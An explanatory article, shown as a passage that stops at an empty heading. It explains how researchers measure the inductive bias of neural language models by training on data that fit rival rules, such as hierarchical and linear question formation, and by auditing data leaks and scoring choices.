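# Testing the inductive bias of language models by controlling what the training data permits

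## Why training data alone do not decide what a model learns

A learner's inductive bias is whatever, apart from the training data at hand, leads it to learn one rule rather than others that also fit those data. Language models are neural networks that assign a probability to each possible next word of a text. Training gradually adjusts a network's weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, so that the training examples become more probable under the model. How the model handles unfamiliar inputs depends partly on those examples and partly on its inductive bias. To tell the two apart, researchers build training data that fit at least two rules, then test the model on inputs where the rules give different answers. Most of this work concerns grammar, but researchers now also use the same design to study the goals and traits that a model picks up in training.

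McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate the idea with an invented word. Someone shows a learner a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner that goes by shape concludes that "blick" means "triangle", while one that goes by colour concludes that it means "blue thing". Fifty more blue triangles would not rule out either meaning, but telling the learner whether a red triangle or a blue circle is a "blick" would.

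"Triangle" and "blue thing" are rival rules, meaning that they agree on the training data but disagree on some other inputs. Blue triangles are ambiguous data because both rules give the same answer on them, while red triangles and blue circles are disambiguating data. A bigger training set does not solve the problem, since any finite set of examples fits more than one generalisation. Adding a red triangle to the blicks rules out "blue thing", but "triangle with straight edges drawn in ink" may still fit.

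The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard, deliberately broad definition of bias in 1980. Gordon and DesJardins quote it in a 1995 survey as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) divide a learning scenario into the learner and the learning environment. The learner consists of its architecture (the layout of the network), learning algorithm and settings. The environment includes the amount and kind of data.

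The division between learner and data depends on the experiment. Pretraining is a model's first, broad training on text, and fine-tuning is later training on a narrower set. If the data in an experiment are a few thousand fine-tuning examples, everything the model learned in pretraining is part of its bias. The same is true of in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The seed, a random number that determines a training run's initial weights and the order of its data, can also change which rule a network learns, so a claim about an architecture needs many runs.

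The rival rules usually come from grammar. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (Kuribayashi and Baldwin, 2023) uses the sentence "A girl with a hat walks". The verb could be singular because its subject, "girl", is singular, which is a hierarchical rule based on phrase structure, or because the nearest noun, "hat", is singular, which is a linear rule based on word order. "Girls with a hat walk" disambiguates the two because it fits only the hierarchical rule. Kuribayashi and Baldwin trained captioning models on 348,861 captions in which the subject, nearest noun and verb were all singular or all plural. They then tested each model on minimal pairs, which are an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence that differ only in the point tested (here "walk" against "walks"), and recorded which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. Early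 in training, models given few or no disambiguating captions scored below chance on the hierarchical rule because they were following the linear one.

### Two tests that cannot reveal bias

Engineers normally split a collection of examples at random, train a model on one part and test it on the held-out part. This detects a model that has only memorised its training set, but it cannot reveal inductive bias, because the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If every blick in the collection is a blue triangle, a model that learned "blick" as "triangle" and one that learned it as "blue thing" both score perfectly.

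Models can score equally well on an ordinary test after learning different rules. McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fit both a hierarchical and a linear rule. Three kinds of network, all with the same mechanism for looking back at the input, had a median accuracy of 1.00 on held-out sentences, over 100 runs each. On disambiguating sentences, where the two rules give different questions, the median share of outputs that began as the hierarchical rule requires was 0.64 for the simple recurrent network, 0.17 for the gated recurrent unit and 0.01 for the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM applied the linear rule almost every time, which its accuracy on held-out sentences did not show.

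The opposite mistake is to train on decisive evidence and credit the learner's bias with the outcome. Suppose the training set contains plenty of red and blue triangles labelled "blick" and plenty of red and blue circles labelled "not a blick". A model that then accepts a new triangle of either colour and rejects a new circle has shown that it can learn "triangle" from such evidence, but a learner with a strong leaning towards colour might have learned it too. Large language models are mostly in this position with grammar. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that the most effective models of 2022 were trained on roughly a thousand times as much text as a typical child encounters, and nobody had removed the sentences that show which grammatical rule is correct. The grammatical skill of such a model is real, but it is poor evidence about which rule the model would have learned without those sentences.

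### The same argument in odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the reasoning exact. For rival rules A and B and training data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable A is than B given the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which represent the learner's inductive bias. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if A is the true rule divided by their probability if B is.

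Take a learner whose prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A. An ambiguous example that is equally probable under both rules has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying 9 by 1 changes nothing, whether it happens ten times or ten million times. The odds after training are still 9 to 1, so the learner's choice reflects its prior odds. Now add three disambiguating examples, each three times as probable under B as under A. The odds go from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1, then to even, then to 1 to 3. (An example can favour B by only 3 to 1, without ruling A out, if the learner allows for noise. Rule A might give the observed answer a probability of 0.25 and rule B 0.75.)

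A few stray disambiguating examples can overturn a strong bias, so researchers have to remove them from the training set before they can infer a bias from the result. A choice made after training on ambiguous data alone shows the direction of the bias but not necessarily its size, because a learner that always acts on the more probable rule behaves the same at odds of 9 to 1 as at 51 to 49. Counting how many disambiguating examples it takes to change the choice gives some idea of the size, and inoculation experiments do this by adding such examples in small numbers.

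This account is idealised, because a neural network has no list of rules with a probability for each. "Prior odds" is shorthand for the combined effect of the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and any earlier training. Saying that a model "prefers" a rule means only that its behaviour matches that rule more consistently than it matches the rival.

### Compatible with both is not equally supported by both

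The arithmetic above relied on ambiguous examples being equally probable under the two rules. This is often not the case, even though the examples fit both rules.

A box holds 100 objects. Forty are triangles, twenty are blue, and ten are both. A teacher who knows what "blick" means draws blicks at random, putting each one back, and by luck they are all blue triangles. If "blick" means "triangle", any particular blue triangle had a 1 in 40 chance of being drawn each time. If it means "blue thing", the chance was 1 in 20. Each draw therefore favours "blue thing" by 2 to 1. A learner whose initial bias gave odds of 9 to 1 for "triangle" has odds of 16 to 9 for "blue thing" after four draws, even though every example fitted both meanings. In general, a rule that fits fewer objects gives each of them a higher probability. Bayesian accounts of learning call this the size principle.

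The effect depends on how the examples arise. If the teacher had picked objects without regard to the word and only said whether each was a blick, both rules would have predicted "yes" for a blue triangle with certainty, and the likelihood ratio would have been 1. A model that learns only to produce an answer for a given input, such as a label for an object or a question for a statement, is in much the same position. A language model trained on running text differs because it learns to predict the sentences themselves, including which kinds of sentence occur at all.

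For such a model, the absence of a sentence type is evidence. Suppose grammar A produces a certain construction in one of every hundred sentences on average, grammar B forbids it, and the two are otherwise alike. A corpus of 1,000 sentences without the construction is then about 23,000 times more probable under B, even though both grammars allow every sentence in it. A researcher who deletes disambiguating sentences from a corpus creates this kind of gap.

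The absence of a type of sentence from the training data can favour one rule over another, depending on which rules are compared. Under both the hierarchical and linear rules for verb agreement, we would expect sentences about girls with a hat. The rules differ only over the form of the verb, so the lack of such sentences is equally strong evidence against both. If one rule permits a construction and the other bans it, the absence of that construction is evidence for the ban.

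Direct evidence consists of training examples of the construction under test that favour one rival rule over another. Indirect evidence consists of other training examples that still bear on which rule is right, even if they have no obvious connection to the construction. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of questions like "Which book did you read?", which may help a learner with sentences like "That book I read" because both put a phrase at the front that would normally come later. The paper also distinguishes positive evidence, which shows that a form is grammatical, from negative evidence, which shows that a form is not. A parent's explicit correction is direct negative evidence.

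Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) show in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* that indirect evidence can, in principle, favour one grammatical rule over another even when the data lack a relevant construction. They modelled an ideal Bayesian learner that could represent both linear and hierarchical grammars. It had no built-in preference between the two types, but it did have a general preference for simpler grammars, which it weighed against how closely each grammar fitted the sentences. From as little as a few hours of speech to children, the learner favoured a hierarchical grammar, which also produced the right form for complex questions of a kind missing from the data.

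Neural language models use indirect evidence too. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, studied the choice between "gave Y the X" and "gave the X to Y". When they removed direct evidence that length and animacy matter to that choice, the models' preferences changed, but the models still tended to put the easier phrase first. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for the sentences that provide indirect evidence in 15 areas of grammar. They estimated how much each training sentence contributed to a model's grammatical preferences, set aside the direct evidence, and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained. Retraining without them lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without random sentences of the same length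 and similar word frequency. So a corpus with every direct example filtered out may still favour one rule, and the model's behaviour then reflects the remaining evidence as well as its bias.

### From Chomsky's argument to an experiment

The design comes from an argument about how children acquire language. Noam Chomsky observed that English speakers form questions by a hierarchical rule, although the sentences that would rule out a simpler linear rule are rare. He wrote in 1971 that a person might "go through life without having heard any of the relevant examples". Children seem to arrive at the hierarchical rule anyway, and Chomsky concluded that they are already biased towards it. This became known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

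Both the premises and the conclusion of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument remain in dispute. One estimate cited by Perfors and colleagues is that the relevant questions make up between 0.045% and 0.068% of the sentences in two collections of child-directed speech. Whether that is too few depends on the learner and on how much indirect evidence it can use. Perfors and colleagues also note that the argument, even if sound, establishes only that some further knowledge guides the child. Showing that this knowledge is innate, or specific to language, requires extra premises. Recent evidence from neural networks is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that neural models generalised better than chance on classic test cases after only 10 million words, but improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew.

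In *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, Wilson (2006) avoided the dispute over what children hear by deliberately limiting what learners heard in an experiment, an approach called the "poverty of the stimulus method". According to slides on the same work, *Similarity and bias in phonological learning*, bias should show most strongly when the learner's input is impoverished. Twenty-two American students learned a spoken game with made-up words. For half of them, "k" became "ch" and "g" became "j" before the vowel of "keep". The other half heard the same changes before the vowel of "cape". Neither group heard what happens to "k" or "g" before the other group's vowel. In the test, both groups played the game with both vowels.

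The "keep" group made the change 35 percentage points more often before the vowel they had practised than before the new one, while the "cape" group made it equally often before both. Since "k" and "ch" sound more alike before the vowel of "keep", Wilson took this as evidence of a bias towards changes between similar sounds. Both groups heard equally narrow evidence, so the size principle does not predict that one group would extend the change further than the other.

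Wilson then fitted two versions of one learning model to the results. The versions were identical except that one had a prior favouring changes between similar sounds. For the "cape" group, the version with the prior accounted for 74% of the variation in responses, and the version without it accounted for 30%. For the "keep" group, both versions accounted for 83%.

Wilson acknowledged that the method has a gap because adult participants bring other knowledge to the task, and experimenters cannot remove that knowledge. A network that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge of English, and a researcher can inspect and edit every sentence it learns from.

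## Choosing rival rules and building data that fit both

To control everything that such a network learns from, a researcher can generate its training sentences from a small artificial grammar. The experiment then takes five steps:

1. Choose two rules and state each one exactly enough for a program to apply it to any input.
2. List every type of sentence that the grammar can generate.
3. Apply both rules to each type and mark the types on which their outputs differ.
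4. Train the network only on the types where the outputs match.
5. Test it on new sentences of those types, to see whether it learned the task, and on the withheld types, to see which rule it learned.

The question experiment by McCoy and colleagues follows these steps, and later researchers have reused its data many times.

### Two rules for forming a question

English turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does" or "don't", to the front. The rival rules differ over which auxiliary moves:

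- Hierarchical rule: move the main verb's auxiliary.
- Linear rule: move the first auxiliary in the sentence.

The sentences come from a grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. An earlier paper by the same researchers, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, prints a 66-word version in full. It amounts to this:

- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
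- A noun phrase is a determiner and a noun ("my newt"), alone or followed by either a prepositional phrase or a relative clause.
- A verb phrase is an auxiliary and a verb, with a second noun phrase if the verb takes an object.
- A prepositional phrase is a preposition, a determiner and a noun ("by the yaks").
- A relative clause begins with "who" or "that" and has its own auxiliary and verb ("who doesn't swim", "that the yaks do amuse").

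Modifiers cannot contain other modifiers, so the number of possible sentences is finite, though it exceeds 10<sup>15</sup>. Every verb has an explicit auxiliary ("does swim", never "swims"), so forming a question only requires moving a word.

The table applies both rules to the main types of sentence.

| Modifier | Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | my newt does swim | does my newt swim? | does my newt swim? |
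| Prepositional phrase on the subject | my newt by the yaks does swim | does my newt by the yaks swim? | does my newt by the yaks swim? |
| Relative clause on the object | my newt does amuse the yak who doesn't swim | does my newt amuse the yak who doesn't swim? | does my newt amuse the yak who doesn't swim? |
| Relative clause on the subject | my newt who doesn't swim does giggle | does my newt who doesn't swim giggle? | doesn't my newt who swim does giggle? |

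The grammar has twelve sentence types, counting every combination of modifiers with and without an object. The rules give different results for the four types with a relative clause on the subject, because these are the only ones in which another auxiliary comes before the main one. These four types are withheld from training. In practice, a program generates sentences from the whole grammar and then filters them, as in *rnn hierarchical biases*, the code released with the 2020 paper.

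If the four types were withheld completely, the network would never be trained on a relative clause attached to a subject. It could learn that subjects do not have them, and its output on the test sentences would be hard to interpret. McCoy and colleagues therefore also trained the network to copy sentences. Each input ends with a marker that calls for either a question or an unchanged copy, and the copying examples include all twelve types. For example, the training data includes "my newt who doesn't swim does giggle" as a sentence to copy, but not the question that goes with it. In the 2018 data, copied sentences of the four critical types made up about a quarter of the training set.

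The 2020 training set had 100,000 examples. The ordinary test set had another 10,000, and what McCoy and colleagues call the generalization set had 10,000 questions of the withheld type.

### Test items that a third rule could solve

McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question on the generalization set, because most networks garbled the rest by cutting it short or swapping similar words. If both auxiliaries in a sentence of the withheld type are the same word, the first word can't show which rule a network used. For example, both rules put "does" first when given "my newt who does swim does giggle". The researchers therefore left such sentences out.

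They also left out sentences like "my newt who the yaks do amuse does giggle", where one auxiliary is plural and the other singular. A network could pick "does" because "newt" is singular, without working out which auxiliary belongs to the main verb, and it would be scored as following the hierarchical rule. After both exclusions, every test item pairs "does" with "doesn't" or "do" with "don't", so a network cannot use number agreement to choose between them.

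A network could also learn a rule based on position, such as "move the third word". This gives the right question for "my newt does swim" but not for "my newt by the yaks does swim", where the auxiliary is the sixth word, so the prepositional phrases in the training data are enough to rule it out. A network may still learn some other third rule, and the test needs a way to detect this. In a 2007 experiment that McCoy and colleagues set out to improve on, Frank and Mathis found that their network's output depended heavily on which auxiliaries the sentence contained, which fits neither rule. In McCoy and colleagues' 2020 experiment, by contrast, the first word of the output was one of the sentence's two auxiliaries over 98% of the time for most networks, so a low score for the hierarchical rule meant that the network was following the linear one.

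### What the networks did with questions

Each network has an encoder that reads the statement and a decoder that writes the output. Some also have attention, which gives the decoder access to individual words of the input. Location-based attention selects a position without regard to the word there, while content-based attention takes the word into account. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each kind from different seeds and reported medians.

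The medians given earlier for the hierarchical rule (0.64 for simple recurrent networks, 0.17 for gated recurrent units (GRUs) and 0.01 for LSTMs) came from networks with content-based attention. Neither content-based nor location-based attention has an obvious connection with grammar, but changing the attention affected the results for two of the three architectures. GRUs scored 0.01 with no attention and 0.78 with location-based attention. For simple recurrent networks, location-based attention lowered the median to 0.43, which is close to a tie because those networks put the first auxiliary in front 45% of the time. The median for LSTMs stayed between 0.01 and 0.05.

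Engineers often treat LSTMs and GRUs as interchangeable, so the gap between them is surprising. McCoy and colleagues traced part of it to how the two update their memory. At each word, an LSTM computes

new value = f × old value + i × candidate

where the candidate lies between −1 and 1, and f and i are weights between 0 and 1. If both weights are close to 1, the value can grow by almost 1 at every word, so the network can use it to count words. In a GRU the two weights add up to 1, which makes the new value an average and keeps it between −1 and 1. McCoy and colleagues built an LSTM that divides f and i by their sum, which imposes the same limit. With location-based attention, its median rose from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its median from 0.78 to 0.54. This fits their suggestion that a network that can easily count words is more likely to learn a rule about word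 order, but the change closed only part of the gap.

They also tried networks designed for hierarchy. The Ordered Neurons LSTM, whose memory updates impose a loose nesting on the sentence, scored only 0.05. Tree-based networks go further, because the researcher supplies the correct parse, a diagram of how the words group into phrases. A tree-based encoder starts with single words and combines the two parts of each phrase into one vector, until one vector represents the whole sentence. A tree-based decoder does the reverse, splitting the sentence vector until it reaches single words.

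When both the encoder and the decoder were tree-based, the median score was 0.99. These networks also wrote the entire question correctly for 69% of the test items, while the others did so for almost none. A tree-based encoder with an ordinary decoder scored 0.13. An ordinary encoder with a tree-based decoder scored 0.90, but its full-sentence accuracy on the ordinary test was 0.00, so the 0.90 is not good evidence of a preference for the hierarchical rule.

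### Why one task is not enough

The GRU's 0.78 looks like a hierarchical bias, and McCoy and colleagues found a similar result in 2018. Of the six designs they tried, only a GRU with attention strongly favoured the main auxiliary. They took this as evidence that a learner might reach the hierarchical rule without being built to consider only hierarchical rules. But a network might favour the main auxiliary for reasons specific to questions, such as how often certain words occur next to each other. A general bias towards hierarchy should also affect other constructions.

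The second task is tense reinflection, which turns a past-tense sentence into the present tense. "My newt swam" becomes "my newt swims", and "my newts swam" becomes "my newts swim". Because "swam" is the same for singular and plural, the network has to use the rest of the sentence to determine which present-tense form is correct. As in the caption experiment, the rival rules are that the verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the most recent noun.

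Both rules turn "my newt by the yak swam" into "my newt by the yak swims", but they disagree on "my newt by the yaks swam", for which the linear rule gives "swim". This time, the sentences to withhold are those in which the subject and the most recent noun differ in number. A list of sentence types that recorded only the position of modifiers would not identify them. The network still sees such sentences as copying examples, but only in the past tense, where the verb has the same form whichever noun it agrees with.

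McCoy and colleagues tested the nine basic combinations of network and attention, the Ordered Neurons LSTM and the fully tree-based network on this task. The table gives the median share of withheld items on which the networks followed the hierarchical rule. A network counts as following the rule if it gets the first word right for questions or the main verb right for tense.

| Network | Attention | Questions | Tense |
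|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | location | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Simple recurrent | content | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GRU | none | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU | location | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GRU | content | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | none | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| LSTM | location | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | content | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ordered Neurons LSTM | none | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tree-based encoder and decoder | none | 0.99 | 0.94 |

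(The table omits the simple recurrent network without attention, which failed the ordinary test on both tasks.)

Every sequential network, which reads and writes word by word without a parse, learned the linear rule for tense. The GRU that scored 0.78 on questions scored 0.00 on tense. A general hierarchical bias therefore cannot explain why it favoured the main auxiliary in questions, and McCoy and colleagues say they do not know what does. Only the fully tree-based network behaved as a learner with such a bias would.

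Two tasks are still a small sample, and later work has added more. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to five tasks and found that the training objective matters too. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) used four tasks to test transformers, the design behind today's large language models. One version had a stack, a last-in, first-out memory that suits nested phrases. Trained on ambiguous questions without parses, it assigned an average probability of 32% to the complete hierarchical question, whereas earlier networks without parses had typically got none right. On German questions and on passives ("the yak amused the newt" to "the newt was amused by the yak"), even the plain transformer preferred the hierarchical rule. But on a version of tense reinflection that uses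 the auxiliary "do", all the transformers, with or without a stack, preferred the linear rule. The stack seems to strengthen a preference for hierarchical rules on some tasks, but testing only questions would have overstated how general that preference is.

### What the tree-based network owed to its trees

The tree-based network may have been unable to learn a linear rule. To check, McCoy and colleagues built four unambiguous training sets, one for each rule in each task. The set for the linear question rule, for example, contained ungrammatical questions such as "doesn't my newt who swim does giggle?" They trained 100 tree-based networks and 100 sequential GRUs on each set.

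Both network designs could learn either rule. On questions, both put the right auxiliary first 100% of the time, whichever rule the data followed. On tense, the sequential networks produced the right main verb 91% of the time under either rule, and the tree-based networks 99%. The rule each design favored on the ambiguous data therefore reflected a bias, not an inability to represent the other rule.

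The tree-based networks had trees in their computation, but they also received the correct parse of each sentence, which the sequential networks did not. To separate the effects of these two differences, McCoy and colleagues gave sequential GRUs the parse as brackets in the text, as in "[[my yak] [does giggle]]". They also trained tree-based networks on uninformative trees that always split off the first remaining word.

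| Network | Correct parse? | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential GRU | no | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Sequential GRU | yes, as brackets | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree-based | no, uninformative trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree-based | yes | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Neither brackets nor tree-shaped computation was enough by itself. Brackets helped with questions but not with tense, and even on questions the networks still chose the linear rule more often than not. Networks whose computation followed the wrong trees did hardly better than networks without trees.

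The parses help the network a great deal, because it receives a tree for its output as well as its input. In the question "does my newt who doesn't swim giggle?", the relative clause keeps its auxiliary, and the correct output tree has a place for it. The linear rule would need a tree of a different shape. The network reached 0.99 with the grammatical structure of both sentences already supplied, so the result does not show that a network with tree-shaped computation would discover that structure by itself.

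### A leak between two tasks

A model might also get indirect evidence about one construction from another. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training GRUs without attention on both tasks together. One task included disambiguating examples that supported the hierarchical rule, while the other stayed ambiguous. If the networks applied the hierarchical rule to the ambiguous task too, their scores on it should rise.

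| Training | Questions ambiguous | Tense ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| One task alone | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Both tasks | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Both tasks, with auxiliaries in the tense sentences | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Combining the tasks made little difference at first, possibly because the sentences looked too different. The question data had "does giggle" where the tense data had "giggles". McCoy and colleagues rewrote the tense sentences with auxiliaries, so that the task was to turn "did giggle" into "does giggle", and trained again. The score stayed near zero for ambiguous questions but jumped to 0.99 for ambiguous tense reinflection.

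McCoy and colleagues thought the jump more likely came from examples of agreement in the question data than from the networks learning from questions that English is hierarchical and applying this to verb agreement. The question data include sentences like "my newts by the yak do swim", which the network has to copy. These sentences passed the filter because they have no relative clause on the subject, so both question rules give the same result. But they do distinguish the two agreement rules, because "do" agrees with "newts" and not with the nearer noun "yak". When the network then has to put "my newts by the yak did swim" into the present tense, the right answer is a sentence of exactly the kind it has practised writing.

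This would also explain why the effect ran in only one direction, since the tense data contain no questions with a relative clause on the subject, and why auxiliaries mattered, since the question data never contain a form like "swims". McCoy and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and called the apparent transfer "likely spurious". One could test it directly by deleting from the question data every sentence whose subject and most recent noun differ in number, retraining the networks, and checking whether the score falls back.

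### Auditing the data for leaks

The filters missed the leak because each one checked only the features that mattered for its own task. An audit should therefore start by listing every feature that any of the rules refers to. In this case, those features are the position of relative clauses, the number of the subject and the number of the most recent noun. A program can label every training sentence with all of them and count each combination, separately for inputs and outputs and for every task, including copying. McCoy and colleagues published a table of this kind in 2018, but it sorts sentences only by their modifiers. An additional column for noun number would have exposed the agreement evidence.

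The next step is to check all the outputs, from every task, against each pair of rival rules and look for any that only one rule allows. There should be none, because even a handful can matter. Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021), in *Structure Here, Bias There*, added disambiguating examples to training sets that had 100,000 examples of each task. Five raised the share of questions with the right auxiliary in front from 36% to 47%, and ten raised it by 19 points. Ten had little effect on passives or tense reinflection. Researchers cannot know in advance how sensitive their task will be, so they cannot safely ignore even a few stray examples.

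Test items also need checking to make sure that both rules apply to them. DuSell and Cotterell found a problem with this in an existing German task on passives. The linear rule was to move the second noun phrase to the front. In training, the second noun phrase was always a direct object, which German puts in the accusative case. In the test sentences, it followed a preposition and was in the dative, so its form often differed from anything the network had learned to move. If a network had learned to move the second noun phrase only when it was accusative, its rule would not have applied to these sentences. DuSell and Cotterell warn that the hierarchical scores may be too high as a result, and they left the task out of their main results.

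When the training set includes a side task, the researcher can also build a version of that task that follows the linear rule. If the side task helps because it teaches hierarchy, the linear version should help less. Mulligan and colleagues tested this with questions, passives and tense reinflection. With hierarchical passives added, accuracy on ambiguous questions was 31 percentage points higher than with questions alone and 35 points higher than with linear passives, which is good evidence that the rule in the side task mattered. Adding tense reinflection raised accuracy on questions by 14 points, but the hierarchical version had no advantage over the linear one, so the extra sentences must have helped in some other way. Mulligan and colleagues suspect that they contained further cues to hierarchical structure.

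Cues like these are indirect evidence, and counting disambiguating examples will not reveal them. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues compared two versions of their question data that differed mainly in the auxiliaries. One used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The other used "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", which agree with the subject. All six designs chose the main auxiliary significantly more often with the second set, although no question in either set favoured one rule.

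The copying examples are included to make the test fair, but they also affect the result. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on the question data with different sets of sentences to copy, using 50 seeds for each set. All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when no copied sentence had a relative clause on the subject, but networks strongly favoured that rule when every copied sentence had one. Unfamiliarity with the test sentences could explain some of the failures but probably not all, because networks also learned the linear rule when about 500 of the 50,000 copied sentences (1%) had such a clause.

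The mix of training sentences affects which rule networks learn on the tense task too, even when every sentence fits both rules. Qin and colleagues varied the share of ambiguous training sentences whose subject had a relative clause rather than a prepositional phrase. Most networks scored below chance on test sentences with prepositional phrases when the share was 5%, but at higher shares, up to 50%, most followed the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence.

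A researcher cannot remove all indirect evidence, since any sentence with structure may supply some. But they can change one suspected cue at a time and retrain the network, keeping the size of the training set fixed. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) does something similar with Wikipedia text, using paired training sets with equal numbers of tokens (words or parts of words) that differ only in whether they contain sentences supporting the hierarchical rule. In a synthetic grammar, the change can be as small as altering how often one phrase type occurs. If such a small change switches the network to the other rule, the original result depended on the particular mixture of sentences, and the researcher should report that mixture along with the score.

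## Scoring the choice and ruling out inability

When a network's score jumps from 0.04 to 0.99, as it did on tense reinflection, the change leaves little doubt about which rule the network switched to. Many results are intermediate scores, which several kinds of behaviour can produce. Even an extreme score may only mean that the network could not learn the other rule.

### Three ways to score

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave language models prompts in which positive film reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews had the label 0. The labels could depend on sentiment or on topic, so the disambiguating items are positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. The simplest score is a share:

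score for rule A = (disambiguating items answered as rule A predicts) / (all disambiguating items)

With only two labels, any answer that breaks one rule fits the other, so the scores for the two rules add up to 1. A model that writes out a whole question can produce something that fits neither rule, so researchers then need to report the share of outputs that fit each rule.

Another common score is the Matthews correlation, which Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, use as their "linguistic bias score". Take rule A's labels as correct. TP and TN are the numbers of items that the model correctly labels 1 and 0, and FP and FN are the numbers that it wrongly labels 1 and 0. Then:

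correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The result is 1 if the model always follows rule A and −1 if it always follows rule B.

Suppose a test has 200 reviews, and the sentiment rule labels half of them 1 and the other half 0. A model follows the rule on 90 reviews in each half, so TP and TN are 90 while FP and FN are 10. The share of answers that follow the rule is 180/200 = 0.9, and the correlation is (8,100 − 100)/√(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 8,000/10,000 = 0.8. For the same answers scored against the topic rule, the share is 0.1 and the correlation is −0.8.

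On a balanced test like this one, where the model does equally well on both halves, the correlation is just twice the share minus 1. The correlation is more useful when one label is much more common than the other. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o saw some labelled examples and then sorted students into "sensing" and "intuitive" learners. It got 112 of the 114 sensing learners right and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly below the 75% it would have got by calling every student a sensing learner, and the correlation was −0.07.

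For language models that assign probabilities to text, the usual score is the share of minimal pairs in which the acceptable sentence gets the higher probability. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it. "Girls with a hat walk" and "Girls with a hat walks" have the same first four words, so the comparison depends only on the verb. Random guessing gives 0.5. The score ignores margins, so a verb that is 1% more probable than the alternative counts as much as one that is 100 times more probable. It also doesn't show whether the model prefers some third option, because one of the two sentences will get the higher probability even if both probabilities are tiny.

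### What a score of 0.5 can mean

Suppose the 200 test reviews come from an unfamiliar website, with half of them short and half long. The researcher adds 200 ambiguous reviews from the same website, half positive film reviews and half negative restaurant reviews. The table shows five imaginary models that all score 0.5 on the disambiguating reviews. The middle columns give the share of answers that follow the sentiment rule, and the last column gives the share of ambiguous reviews that the model labels correctly.

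| What the model does | Positive restaurant | Negative film | Short | Long | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a rule at random for each review | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Uses sentiment for short reviews, topic for long ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Always answers 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guesses, because the reviews are unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
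| Answers 1 only for positive film reviews | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Only the model in the top row is indifferent between the rules. The ambiguous reviews distinguish it from the model that is guessing, because a model that has carried over either rule to the new website will get them right. This is why Warstadt and colleagues include ambiguous sentences built from new templates.

Scoring each item type separately reveals a model that uses different rules for different items, but only if the researcher thinks of the relevant type. Splitting the reviews by star rating, for example, would not reveal the second model in the table. It also helps to score each training run separately, since an average of 0.5 may come from half the runs following one rule and half following the other.

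Breaking down the results by label shows whether a model always gives the same answer. Prompted models are especially prone to this because they may favour the most common or most recent label in the prompt. To counter this, Si and colleagues put equal numbers of each label in the prompt, shuffled the examples and corrected the label probabilities for any overall bias towards one answer.

The last model in the table has learned a third rule that fits all the training data, which requires a review to be both positive and about a film. Every disambiguating review has only one of these properties, so the model answers 0 to all of them and appears to be a model that always answers 0. Its perfect score on the ambiguous reviews shows that it uses both labels.

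A researcher can look for third rules more systematically by writing each candidate as a program and comparing its predictions with the model's. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this with transformers that predict the next state in a random sequence. Two of its four candidate predictors use only the sequence in the prompt, counting either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. The other two use the same counts to identify which training process generated the sequence, then predict from that process. Comparing the network with all four at any point in training shows whether it has memorised the training processes and which statistics it uses. If no candidate matches the network's predictions, the list is incomplete.

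### Controls before claiming a preference

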